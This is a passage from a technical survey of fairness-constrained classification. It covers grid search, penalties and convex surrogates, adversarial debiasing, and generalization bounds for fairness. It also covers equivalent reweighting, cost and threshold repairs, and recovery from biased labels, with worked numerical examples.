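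For users who need a deterministic rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one rule at each of many fixed surcharges and choosing the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. This *grid search* is practical with two groups because demographic parity then requires varying only one surcharge. But in the worked example, no surcharge produces a rule with a gap below 30 points. With more detailed features, rules trained at neighbouring surcharges would treat fewer people differently, so one of them might come close to the limit.

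### Penalties and convex stand-ins

Penalty methods fix the penalty per unit of gap in advance and train the model once. The *prejudice remover*, an early example, adds a discrimination penalty to the loss of logistic regression. A penalty is easy to include in most training procedures, but it does not set the size of the gap. If the learner in the worked example can use the group and randomize, a penalty below 0.3 per unit of gap leaves the gap at 30 points, and a higher penalty removes it. No penalty reliably produces a gap of 10 points. On other data the gap may shrink more gradually, but the user still has to find the right penalty by trial and error.

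Both penalties and constraints face a computational problem. A selection rate changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary, so small changes to a model's weights usually have no effect on it and then suddenly produce a jump. Standard training needs a smooth function, preferably a convex one. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, therefore replace the gap in selection rates with the covariance between group and distance from the decision boundary:

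| (1/n) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i) | ≤ c

Here z_i is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is the average of z_i, and d(x_i) is person i's distance from the boundary, positive on the accepting side. The covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average distances. For a linear rule, the covariance is linear in the weights, so a standard solver can find the best solution.

Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimizing the covariance while keeping the loss within a factor of 1 + γ of its lowest value. They intend this for employers who can justify some disparity as a business necessity. A variant limits the loss for each person separately, so it can avoid rejecting selected people whom the unconstrained model would accept.

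On Adult and a bank marketing data set, Zafar and colleagues found that a lower covariance went with a higher statistical rate, but they call this relation "only empirically observed". The worked data show how it can fail. Suppose a logistic regression takes the group, the score and their combination as inputs, and its covariance must be exactly zero. It gives A's high scorers a 68% probability of a positive label and A's low scorers 5%, compared with 77% and 18% in B. With a cutoff of one half, it still accepts all high scorers and nobody else, so the gap remains 30 points.

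Zafar and colleagues exclude group membership from the features, which rules out this solution. But a group-blind logistic regression on the same data is hardly better. Tightening the constraint can shrink the covariance to a quarter of its original value without changing any decisions, and tightening it further makes the model reject everyone.

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) reports the same failure in real data. It compares models trained without a constraint, models trained with Zafar and colleagues' constraint set to zero, and models trained with SearchFair, the paper's own method. The data sets were Adult and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For CelebA, the task was to use descriptions of each picture to predict whether the person was smiling, and the groups were men and women. The stand-in in the table is the difference between the groups'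 average scores.

| Data and model | Training | Stand-in | True gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| CelebA, linear | Zafar and colleagues | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| CelebA, linear | SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |
| Adult, curved boundary | No constraint | 0.52 | 21 points | 18% |
| Adult, curved boundary | Zafar and colleagues | 0.02 | 20 points | 18% |
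| Adult, curved boundary | SearchFair | 0.02 | 1 point | 24% |

The constraint reduced the stand-in for the fairness gap almost to zero but barely reduced the gap itself. On CelebA, the stand-in was almost as large for the fair model as for the unconstrained one. A small stand-in value is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness.

Lohaus and colleagues give two reasons why balancing the groups' average scores may not close the true gap between them. First, shifting a straight boundary sideways changes who is accepted but adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the difference between the group averages stays the same. Second, a flexible model can balance the averages by giving a few people extreme scores. A linear model trained on the Adult dataset with the same constraint achieved a true gap of zero, but only by giving everyone the same prediction.

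Other stand-ins have different weaknesses. Lohaus and colleagues examined a method that uses one function to bound the gap from above and another to bound it from below. The method has a guarantee, but on their example data the problem had no solution unless the permitted gap exceeded 113 points, which is above the maximum possible gap of 100. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a curve based on the hyperbolic tangent, which follows the jump at the boundary more closely than earlier stand-ins. The curve is not convex, so training may stop at a local optimum.

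SearchFair keeps a convex stand-in but uses it only in training, where it adds the stand-in to the loss with a weight λ. It then measures the true gap of the resulting model on the training data. If one weight produces a model that favours group A and another produces one that favours group B, it tries the weight halfway between them, and repeats this until the gap is close to zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the gap changes continuously with λ under certain conditions, so some weight must give no gap. One condition is that practically nobody lies exactly on the decision boundary. The worked data violate it because hundreds of people share each score and would cross the boundary together. The proof also does not guarantee accuracy, and the 24% error on Adult is what a model achieves by rejecting everyone.

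### Adversarial training

*Adversarial debiasing* replaces the formula for unfairness with a second model, the *adversary*, which learns to predict each person's group from the predictor's output. At the same time, the predictor learns to predict the label and to make the adversary's predictions less accurate. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the predictor's output only has to avoid revealing the group among people with the same label.

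If the adversary is as good as possible and the training uses a suitable loss, the adversary's failure to learn anything about the group from the output means that the output is independent of the group, which is demographic parity. But a particular adversary may fail only because it is weak.

The adversary's loss function matters even when the adversary is perfect. Suppose that a predictor in the worked example selects 50% of A and 30% of B, and that the adversary receives only the decisions and is trained to guess each person's group correctly as often as possible. The accepted people include 300 from A and 120 from B, and the rejected people include 300 from A and 280 from B. The best guess is "A" in both cases, so the decisions do not help the adversary, despite the 20-point gap in selection rates. An adversary that estimates probabilities and minimizes the logarithmic loss would detect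 the gap, because its best achievable loss improves whenever the predictor's output carries any information about the group.

With neural networks, the two models may also keep changing in response to each other without converging, and the convergence proof for the reductions method does not apply. Defrance and colleagues found a statement about guarantees in the documentation for the main reductions algorithm in both AIF360 and Fairlearn, but none for the grid search in AIF360. For adversarial debiasing and the prejudice remover, only a reader with advanced knowledge of fairness methods could deduce whether a guarantee exists.

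### Constraints that fail on new records

A predictor that meets the true fairness constraint on its training data can still violate it on new people. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained a neural network on CelebA and found that the difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for error.

This happens partly because a large network can classify every training record correctly. It then satisfies equalized odds on those records, so the constraint does not affect training. The network still makes mistakes on new records, and it tends to make them more often in subgroups with few training examples.

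Deng and colleagues respond by requiring a wider margin between the decision boundary and the training records of small subgroups. During training, they subtract an amount from the score of the correct class, so the model has to be right by at least that much. The amount is larger for rarer labels and can be larger still for the rarer group within a label. The method is based on a bound in which each subgroup contributes a term proportional to 1/(margin × √size), so a wider margin can compensate for having few records.

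The problem is milder for models that cannot memorize the data. Training usually pushes the gap to the limit, because a larger gap permits higher accuracy. If the gap on the training sample is exactly at the limit, the true gap will exceed it about half of the time through sampling error alone. In the worked example with the group visible, 95% confidence that the true gap is at most 10 points would require a training limit of about 6 points, which would lower accuracy by slightly more than 1 point.

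*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reduces overfitting by using two data sets. Training is a game between a learner, which fits the model on one data set, and an opponent, which sets penalty weights according to constraint violations on the other. The second data set affects the model only through these few weights, which leaves little room for overfitting to it. Cotter and colleagues report a significant improvement in both theory and experiments.

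*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) reports a smaller benefit. On Adult, using two data sets only slightly increased how often the constraint held, and the error varied more because the model had fewer records to learn from. A separate data set removes the overfitting, but the true gap still exceeds the limit in many cases. The paper's own method addresses the sampling problem directly by letting the user choose how often the constraint should hold, for example 90% of the time, and it achieved the chosen frequency in the experiments.

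### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory relates the failure on new records to how much a model has absorbed from its training data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with three kinds of fairness penalty. In all cases the networks were less fair on new data than in training, especially when there were few records, and some penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. For demographic parity, the simplest version of their bound on the expected difference is

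√( (n/2) × E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] × I )

where I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups in the training data. With the group sizes of the worked example and an I of 1 nat, the bound is 9 points. A model that memorizes its records has a much larger I, and the bound may then say nothing. For equalized odds, the size of the smallest combination of group and label takes the place of the group sizes.

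Since the bound is lowest when the groups are equally large, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and gender as the protected attribute, this reduced the disparity on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For the prejudice remover, the disparity fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

The bound does not explain the tenfold improvements. Even if 80% of the records came from one group, the bound would be only 1.6 times as large as with equal groups, and balanced batches add no new people. A more likely reason is that balancing makes the penalty less noisy, since a penalty calculated on a small batch is very noisy when the batch contains few members of one group. Balancing the batches takes little extra work and seems worth trying, but the experiment is weak evidence for the theory.

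*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) identifies two conditions under which a parity gap measured in training carries over to the population. The model's dependence on the training sample must grow more slowly than the number of records, and the smaller group's share must not shrink towards zero. Limiting what the model reveals about the group labels in the training data is not enough, because the model can still overfit the other features.

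Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, make the guarantee part of the training objective. Their approach, PAC-Bayesian theory, starts with a *prior* π, a set of weights on the rules chosen before seeing the data, and measures how far the final weights ρ have moved from it. They extend an earlier result to show that, with probability 1 − δ, the true gap of the randomized classifier is at most the gap in training plus, for each group,

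√( [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n_g / δ)] / (2n_g) )

The user can calculate every term in this bound, which is not true of Agarwal and colleagues' theorem. Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter version and train the model to minimize a combination of the bounds on error and unfairness, so training produces both a model and bounds on its error and unfairness.

For small data sets, the certificate is still weak. In the worked example, if the prior gives all 16 rules equal weight, the first bound guarantees with 95% probability that the randomized classifier with a 10-point gap has a true gap of at most 30 points, the same as the unconstrained rule's gap in training. The tighter version lowers this only to 29. A direct test on 1,000 fresh records would have a margin of about 13 points instead of 20, but those records would have to be collected or withheld from training.

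Bastian and colleagues also cover deterministic classifiers that take a weighted majority vote among the rules. Such a vote needs a separate proof, because a fair mix can produce an unfair vote. The mix with the 10-point gap gives two-thirds of its weight to the rule that accepts all high scorers, so the vote always matches that rule and the gap returns to 30 points. The usual way of converting a PAC-Bayesian bound for a mix into one for the vote gives only an upper bound on each group's error. Bounding the difference between two groups also requires a lower bound, which Bastian and colleagues obtain from a more recent result.

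## When repaired data and a constrained learner give the same predictor

On the worked data, the reductions method reached exact parity by adding 0.5 to the loss for accepting someone from A and subtracting 0.75 from the loss for accepting someone from B. Ordinary training on suitably reweighted records gives the same rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Resampled data, group-specific losses in training and separate group thresholds applied after training can all produce the *fair Bayes-optimal classifier*, the most accurate rule of any kind that meets a given fairness limit on the true distribution.

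### A threshold for each group

Let η be the probability that someone with given features in a given group has a positive label. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose η exceeds one half, because accepting them instead of rejecting them adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions.

An acceptance also changes the gap in selection rates. Accepting people from A who make up a share q of all applicants widens the gap by q/p_A, where p_A is A's share of the applicants. Accepting the same number from B narrows it by q/p_B. If each unit of gap carries a price t, accepting someone is worthwhile when 2η − 1 exceeds t/p_A in group A, or −t/p_B in group B. Rearranged, this gives

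accept in A if η > 1/2 + t/(2p_A)

accept in B if η > 1/2 − t/(2p_B)

The correct t is the smallest value that brings the gap within the limit. Zeng and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is optimal using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the statistical test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. Finding the fair rule and finding that test both require maximizing one total while limiting another, and both totals are linear in the probabilities of acceptance.

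For exact parity on the worked data, t is 0.3 and the thresholds are 75% in A and 12.5% in B. B's threshold moves further because B is smaller, so each acceptance changes its selection rate more. High scorers in B have an η of 66.7%, well above their threshold. Low scorers are below the threshold in both groups, and A's high scorers are exactly at theirs, with an η of 75%.

Equal opportunity also leads to group thresholds, but t now prices the gap among positives. The thresholds are 1/(2 − t/P(A, positive)) and 1/(2 + t/P(B, positive)), which come to 75% and 25% on the worked data, with t = 0.2. Equalized odds needs two prices, one for the gap among positives and one for the gap among negatives. With more than two groups, each group has its own price and the prices sum to zero, although Zeng and colleagues prove this only for exact demographic parity. (In the 2024 text, the corollary for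 parity omits the 2 in the denominator, and the printed search procedure changes t in the wrong direction when the gap is too large.)

### Why the frontier is convex

The *frontier* gives the lowest possible error at each permitted gap. It is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points, because rules can be mixed. For example, tossing a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the best rule for a gap of 20 points and the best rule for a gap of zero gives a gap of 10 points and an error halfway between those of the two rules. The best rule for a gap of 10 points can't have a higher error than this mixture.

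Zeng and colleagues prove convexity in a different way, and their proof also gives the slope. At any point on the frontier, removing a little more of the gap lowers accuracy by t times the amount removed. In the worked data, the slope is a constant 0.3 points of accuracy per point of gap, the same rate found in the previous section, because only the decisions for A's high scorers change. Accepting low scorers in B instead would lower accuracy by 0.34 points per point of gap.

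With more detailed features, the trade-off between accuracy and parity becomes a curve. The closer a predictor is to parity, the more accuracy it loses with each further reduction in the gap. Suppose a finer score showed that 120 of A's high scorers had a 60% chance of a positive label and the other 240 had an 82.5% chance. Rejecting the 120 would remove the first 20 points of the gap and lower accuracy by 0.12 points per point of gap removed. Removing the last 10 would lower accuracy by 0.34 points per point, because accepting some of B's low scorers would then be the option that lost the least accuracy.

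The frontier is also a useful benchmark because it separates the accuracy lost to a fairness limit from the accuracy lost by using a particular learner. Locating it requires η, which ordinary records with yes-or-no labels don't contain. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) therefore uses the threshold formula of Zeng and colleagues to estimate the frontier from *soft labels*, which give a probability for each record.

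### Turning thresholds into weights and costs

A likelihood ratio shows why reweighting can do the work of a threshold. In a lemma, Sharma and colleagues write the most accurate group-aware rule as: accept features x in group g if

P(x | positive, g) / P(x | negative, g) ≥ P(negative, g) / P(positive, g)

Weights that depend only on group and label preserve the distribution of features within each combination of the two, so they don't change the left side. They do change the right side, which moves the group's threshold. Multiplying the weights of the group's positives by 1 − H and its negatives by H makes an ordinary learner, which cuts at one half, behave as if the threshold were H.

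Zeng and colleagues resample the data so that positives from group g make up a share c_g(1 − H_g)P(g, positive) of the new data and negatives from group g make up a share c_g H_g P(g, negative), where the constants c_g make all the shares add up to one. They prove that the unconstrained Bayes-optimal classifier for the new distribution is a fair Bayes-optimal classifier for the original one, assuming that practically nobody lies exactly on a threshold and that the classifier can use group membership.

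The table gives the weights for the worked data, multiplied by 2 for easier comparison, next to the weights that equalize base rates.

| Group and label | Records | Weight for equal base rates | Weight for a fair predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A, negative | 300 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| B, positive | 100 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| B, negative | 300 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

With the weights in the last column, A's high scorers have a positive weight of 270 × 0.5 = 135 and a negative weight of 90 × 1.5 = 135, so the two are tied. If the predictor accepts half of these high scorers at random, it selects 30% of each group and is 73% accurate, the same as the solution from the reductions method.

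The costs from the previous section yield the same four numbers. Agarwal and colleagues convert costs to weights by taking the difference between the costs of rejecting and accepting a record. With the surcharge of 0.5, rejecting a positive from A costs 1 and accepting one costs 0.5, so the weight is 0.5. For a negative from A, the costs are 0 and 1.5, so the weight is 1.5. The discount of 0.75 in B gives weights of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for positives and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for negatives. The total cost of any rule equals its weighted error plus a constant, so a learner that minimizes one also minimizes the other.

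Zeng and colleagues' own in-training method penalizes mistakes on positives by 1 − H and mistakes on negatives by H, which again amounts to the same weights. Their post-processing method estimates η with an ordinary model and applies the two thresholds directly.

### Fair data or a fair predictor

The base-rate weights give both groups a base rate of 40%, while the weights for a fair predictor give A a base rate of 25% and B one of 70%. The latter lower the statistical rate of the labels from 0.5 to 0.36 and reverse which group has the higher base rate, so someone who judged this repair by the labels would think it had made the data less fair.

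Testing the predictor on the repaired records would be just as misleading. The predictor selects 30% of each group among real applicants, but 22.5% of A and 60% of B in the weighted population.

Of all the weights that achieve label parity, the base-rate weights change the data least, with a KL divergence of 0.032 nats, as shown earlier. The weights that produce a fair predictor have a divergence of 0.258 nats, even with constants c_g that keep the groups at their original sizes. Reweighting A alone would be enough here, since nobody in B has an η between 12.5% and 50%, but the divergence would still be 0.086 nats. A user who asks for label parity with the least change to the data will therefore never get the weights that produce a fair predictor.

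The recipe also explains why base-rate weights often help without reaching parity. Applied in reverse, it converts the weights of 0.8 and 1.2 in A to a threshold of 1.2/(0.8 + 1.2) = 60%, and the weights in B to a threshold of 33.3%. Both thresholds move in the right direction, but how far they move depends only on the base rates. How much the gap shrinks depends on how many people have an η between the old and new thresholds. In the worked data nobody does, so the selection rates stay the same.

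### Finding the price, and the experiments

The price t depends on the population, so Zeng and colleagues search for it. Their resampling method works as follows:

1. Train on the original data and measure the gap. If it is within the limit, stop.
2. Otherwise choose a t halfway along the range of possible values, calculate the four shares and resample the records.
3. Train a new predictor on the result and measure its gap on the original records.
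4. Raise t if the gap is still too large, lower it if the gap is smaller than necessary, and repeat.

Each round adds records to the previous sample or removes them, because drawing a new random sample every round would make the predictors unstable. Training a large model many times is slow, so for neural networks Zeng and colleagues adjust t during a single training run. They train for a quarter of the planned passes through the data and then update t 15 times. The version with costs uses the same search.

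They first tested the three methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the optimum. With 10,000 training records and a permitted gap of 10 points, the best possible accuracy was 73.6%. Resampling reached 73.5%, costs and thresholds both reached 73.6%, and all three had an average gap of 10.0 points. Under exact parity, the best possible accuracy was 72.7%, and all three methods reached 72.2% with an average gap of 1.3 points. The setting was favourable because the optimal rules were linear and the learner, logistic regression, fits linear rules.

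They then trained small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and a law school admissions dataset, using 50 random training/test splits of each. The table shows average gaps on the test data, in percentage points.

| Data | Permitted gap | Resampling | Costs | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Adult | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
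| COMPAS | 12 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Law school | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Law school | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The average gaps are mostly close to the limits, but when an average is at the limit, many individual runs exceed it. The methods target a chosen gap without guaranteeing that any one run stays within it. On COMPAS, with a limit of 12 points, the standard deviation across runs was about 4 points.

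Zeng and colleagues also compared their resampling with two older repairs. One only adds synthetic positives to the disadvantaged group. It could remove the gap, but was less accurate than the resampling at every level of disparity. The other, by Feldman and colleagues, was reasonably accurate but never reached parity. Zeng and colleagues describe that repair as changing labels, whereas the original changes features, so this may not be a test of the original method. The published version, by Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), claims higher accuracy than earlier pre-processing only at low levels of disparity.

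### Restricted rules

The conversion between costs and weights holds for every hypothesis class because it is an identity for each record. But thresholds applied after training can adjust only what the model has learned, and a model from a restricted class may have lost useful information.

Suppose a learner may use the group and one of two tests. The first test, a score, gives 82% accuracy with a 30-point gap in selection rates, and the second gives 80% accuracy with no gap. Ordinary training chooses the score, and adjusting the thresholds on the score reaches parity at 73% accuracy. Training with costs or weights can instead make the learner switch to the second test, by applying a penalty of just over 0.11 in group A and the matching reduction in group B. This switch takes the gap from 30 points to zero with nothing in between, so a user who wanted a 10-point gap would need a randomized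 mix of rules.

This is why Agarwal and colleagues object that post-processing may miss the most accurate fair classifier. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (2024) proves that post-processing is optimal when the original model is Bayes-optimal, and cites an empirical study by Cruz and Hardt suggesting that such failures are rare on real data. Both positions can be right, since modern models are usually flexible enough to use all the features. The risk is greater with a very simple model chosen so that people can understand it.

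### Group-blind predictors

If the predictor can't use the group, two people with the same features must face the same threshold. For demographic parity, Zeng and colleagues derive the rule

accept if P(positive | x) > 1/2 + t[P(A | x) − p_A] / (2p_A p_B)

The threshold now rises with the probability that someone with these features belongs to A, so members of B whose features are typical of A also face a higher threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends this to several protected attributes, where the threshold depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats the group-aware problem as the special case in which the probability of membership is always 0 or 1.

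Weights calculated for a group-aware learner don't carry over to a group-blind one. With the weights in the last column of the earlier table, the positive share is 65% among high scorers and 12% among low scorers. A group-blind learner trained on these weights accepts all high scorers and nobody else, so the gap is still 30 points.

Zeng and colleagues give a separate resampling recipe for group-blind predictors, which multiplies A's positives by 1 − t/p_A and B's negatives by 1 − t/p_B before rescaling. The recipe fails on the worked data because parity requires a t of 0.73, corresponding to the surcharge of 1.22 from the previous section. The factors are then −0.22 for A's positives and −0.83 for B's negatives, and a data set can't contain a negative number of records. When the predictor has access to the group, the factors can't become negative, because the gap always closes first.

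Costs still work at that penalty, since a cost can be any number. Agarwal and colleagues' conversion handles the problem by changing each label to the decision with the lower cost. All of A's positives become negatives with a weight of 0.22, and all of B's negatives become positives with a weight of 0.83. If the label stands for a repaid loan, the equivalent "repair" would record every repayment in A as a default and every default in B as a repayment. Applying the penalty during training has the same effect on the predictor without creating false records that someone might later use for another purpose.

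### Ties and small samples

The main theorem excludes ties, but the worked example has 360 tied people. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues show that when there are ties, the optimal rule must randomize among the tied people with the right probability. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) finds that randomization is also needed when there are more than two possible labels.

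Weights can't specify that probability. A deterministic learner trained on the reweighted data accepts either all of A's high scorers or none of them, and misses parity either way. The weights in A are the same for demographic parity and equal opportunity, because both put A's threshold at 75%. The predictor satisfies one criterion if it rejects half of the tied people and the other if it rejects one in nine.

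In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) randomize among several thresholds within each group to minimize the expected number of changed decisions while meeting the fairness constraints. On COMPAS and a set of income records, this approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together.

Small samples make thresholds unreliable even without ties. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), also by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, shows that parity reduces accuracy further when the sample is finite, because the learner has to estimate each group's threshold. In the worked data, the observed 75% share of positives among 360 high scorers has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If a lender kept the old weights and trained on a new sample, the learner would accept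 all of A's high scorers if that share were 76% and reject them all if it were 74%.

Unlike weights and costs, resampling also discards data. A new set of 1,000 records in the required proportions would contain only 88 of B's 300 negatives and about two copies of each of B's 100 positives.

### Repaired data for an unknown learner

Agarwal and colleagues criticize earlier data repairs for seeking one data set that works for every learning algorithm, which in practice leaves substantial unfairness. Zeng and colleagues' recipe avoids that problem by assuming a learner that knows each person's group, estimates η accurately and accepts people whose estimated η is above one half. The next table shows the selection rates among real applicants if a downstream learner departs from these assumptions.

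| Downstream predictor | Base-rate weights, A and B | Weights for a fair predictor, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule, knows the group, accepts half of any tie | 60% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Most accurate rule, group-blind | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% |
| Accepts at random with the weighted probability, knows the group | 43.5% and 33.3% | 31.8% and 52.5% |

With the randomizing predictor, the weights designed for parity create a gap of 21 points in B's favour, twice the gap left by the base-rate weights. A different cutoff causes a similar problem, since a bank that accepts only applicants with an estimated probability above 60% would reject everyone in A.

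For the kind of learner the theorem assumes, the weights transfer between models because the thresholds depend on the population, not the algorithm. A data holder could estimate η with one model, calculate t, and release reweighted records to someone who trains another. If both models are accurate and ties are rare, the second predictor will be close to the fair optimum. The recipient needs no fairness software or special loss function.

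The search procedure resamples the data, trains the predictor, measures the gap and adjusts the data again, so whoever repairs the data must also control the training or receive reports from it. The faster version changes the data while the model is still learning, which makes it an in-training intervention that applies its costs through the sample. The search procedure is useful for learners that accept neither costs nor weights, but the resulting data set is tuned to one fairness measure, one permitted gap and one way of making decisions, and its labels are further from parity than the original ones.

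## Historical labels that are themselves biased

The unconstrained rule's 82% accuracy in the worked data is its rate of agreement with the recorded labels. If some of those labels are wrong, its rate of agreement with the truth may be quite different, and a fairness constraint that lowers agreement with the labels may raise agreement with the truth. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that if the labels encode past unfairness, the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a trade-off between fairness and unfairness.

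Few data sets contain both a biased label and a trustworthy one. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one on school performance. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels, but their accuracy rose with fairness when they were tested on the unbiased labels. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair model scored lower than an unfair one on biased labels and about the same on the true labels. The effect of fairness on accuracy depends on how the labels are biased.

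### Positives that go missing

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse two ways records can misrepresent a disadvantaged group B while describing group A correctly. Some of B's positive examples may never enter the data, or labellers may record some as negative.

Their illustration of missing positives starts from a group in which half the people qualify, meaning that the most accurate rule would accept them. The features do not determine the label completely, so a third of the qualified people are negative and a third of the unqualified are positive. Only one in three of B's positives then enters the records. For a group of 900, the numbers are:

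| People in B | True positives and negatives | Positives and negatives in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 and 150 | 100 and 150 |
| Unqualified | 150 and 300 | 50 and 300 |

Negative labels now outnumber positive ones even among the qualified people in B, so ordinary training rejects everyone in B. Suppose A also has 900 people, with the same true proportions and complete records. The next table compares the result of ordinary training with the true best rule, which accepts the qualified people in both groups, and with the rule that is most accurate on the records among those that satisfy demographic parity.

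| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70% | 58.3% |
| True best rule | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Most accurate under demographic parity | 65% | 65.3% |

Someone who sees only the records would conclude that treating B fairly costs 3.3 points of accuracy. In fact it gains 8.3.

Equal opportunity leads the learner to the true best rule. Positives go missing at random, so the qualified share of those that remain does not change. The best rule accepts 100 of B's 150 recorded positives and 300 of A's 450, two thirds in both groups, so it satisfies the constraint on the biased records. The constraint also rules out the tempting alternative of rejecting everyone in B alone, because a learner that does so must reject everyone in A too, which lowers accuracy on the records to 60%.

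Demographic parity, by contrast, excludes the best rule, because that rule selects 50% of A but only 250 of the 600 people recorded in B (41.7%). To equalize the rates, the learner accepts all of B's qualified people but rejects a sixth of A's. This is still a large improvement on ordinary training.

Reweighting also works. If each of B's positives counts three times, the qualified people in B again have 300 positives to 150 negatives. If the groups truly have equal base rates, the user doesn't need to know how many positives are missing, because they can infer B's true base rate from A's records. The milder base-rate weights of Kamiran and Calders would also be enough here, since they bring positives back above half of the weight among B's qualified people, to 57%.

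### Positives recorded as negative

Suppose that all of B's 900 people are in the data but half of the positives are labeled negative. The qualified people then have 150 recorded positives and 300 negatives, and the unqualified have 75 and 375. The best rule still accepts two thirds of the recorded positives, so it remains compatible with equal opportunity.

Equalized odds rules out the best rule, because that rule accepts 300 of B's 675 recorded negatives (44%) but only 150 of A's 450 (33%). Most of the B positives mislabelled as negatives are qualified, so a rule that rightly accepts them appears lenient towards B's negatives. This problem does not arise when positives are missing from the data rather than mislabelled, because B's recorded negatives are then genuine.

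Blum and Stangl's judgment that demographic parity is also inadequate in this case seems too harsh. Changing labels does not change anyone's features, so a rule's selection rates stay the same, as *How to be fair?* (2024) proves in general. The best rule selects half of each group, so it satisfies parity on the biased records.

Wrong labels may do more damage in practice than underrepresentation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares models trained after flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels with models trained on fewer members of that group. Flipping labels reduced fairness considerably more. The comparison does not cover removing only the group's positive examples, which would also distort its base rate.

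Reweighting can fail when both kinds of bias occur together. In an example from Blum and Stangl, the features completely determine the true label, and a quarter of each group is positive. If group B has 800 people, 200 are positive. If two thirds of the negatives then go missing and half of the positives are labeled negative, 400 records remain, 100 of them labeled positive. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. With half of the positives mislabeled, a little more bias would make the learner reject all of them, whereas equal opportunity still recovers the right rule.

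### When recovery works

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers both kinds of bias. Let r be B's share of the true population, κ the label noise (one third in the example), β₊ and β₋ the shares of B's positives and negatives that enter the data, and ν the share of its recorded positives whose label then becomes negative. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the true best rule if

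(1 − r)(1 − 2κ) + r[(1 − κ)β₊(1 − 2ν) − κβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2κ) + r[(1 − κ)β₋ − κβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

On the recorded data, the first inequality ensures that the best rule beats rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it beats accepting everyone. Both are easier to satisfy when A is large, because A's correct records then outweigh B's biased ones. With missing positives, as in the example above, they hold if B is less than 75% of the population. With half of the positives mislabelled, B must be less than 50%. If B is at most a quarter of the population and κ is below one third, the inequalities hold for any amount of bias short of erasing all of B's positives.

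The theorem's assumptions are much more restrictive than the inequalities. The best rule must have the same acceptance rate and the same error rate in each group, which makes the true base rates equal. Bias must affect B's positives at random, regardless of their features. The learner must be able to use a separate rule for each group, and the theorem does not account for sampling error.

Equal base rates are sometimes plausible. Blum and Stangl cite offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If the base rates actually differ, however, the equal opportunity constraint can do harm. In the worked data, if all the labels are correct, it excludes the best rule and lowers real accuracy by 2 points.

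Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these conditions. They observe that the bias lowers the recorded probabilities in B without changing their order, so a suitable threshold for B can undo it, and equal opportunity produces one. They prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the noise may differ from person to person if it stays below one half and the base rates remain equal.

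The theorem also requires a clear gap between the people the best rule accepts and those it rejects, since otherwise a slightly misplaced threshold would change some decisions. For data without such a gap, Sharma and Deshpande set aside the people whose chance of a positive label is close to one half. They prove that the constrained learner decides correctly about everyone else if the best rule for those people satisfies equal opportunity.

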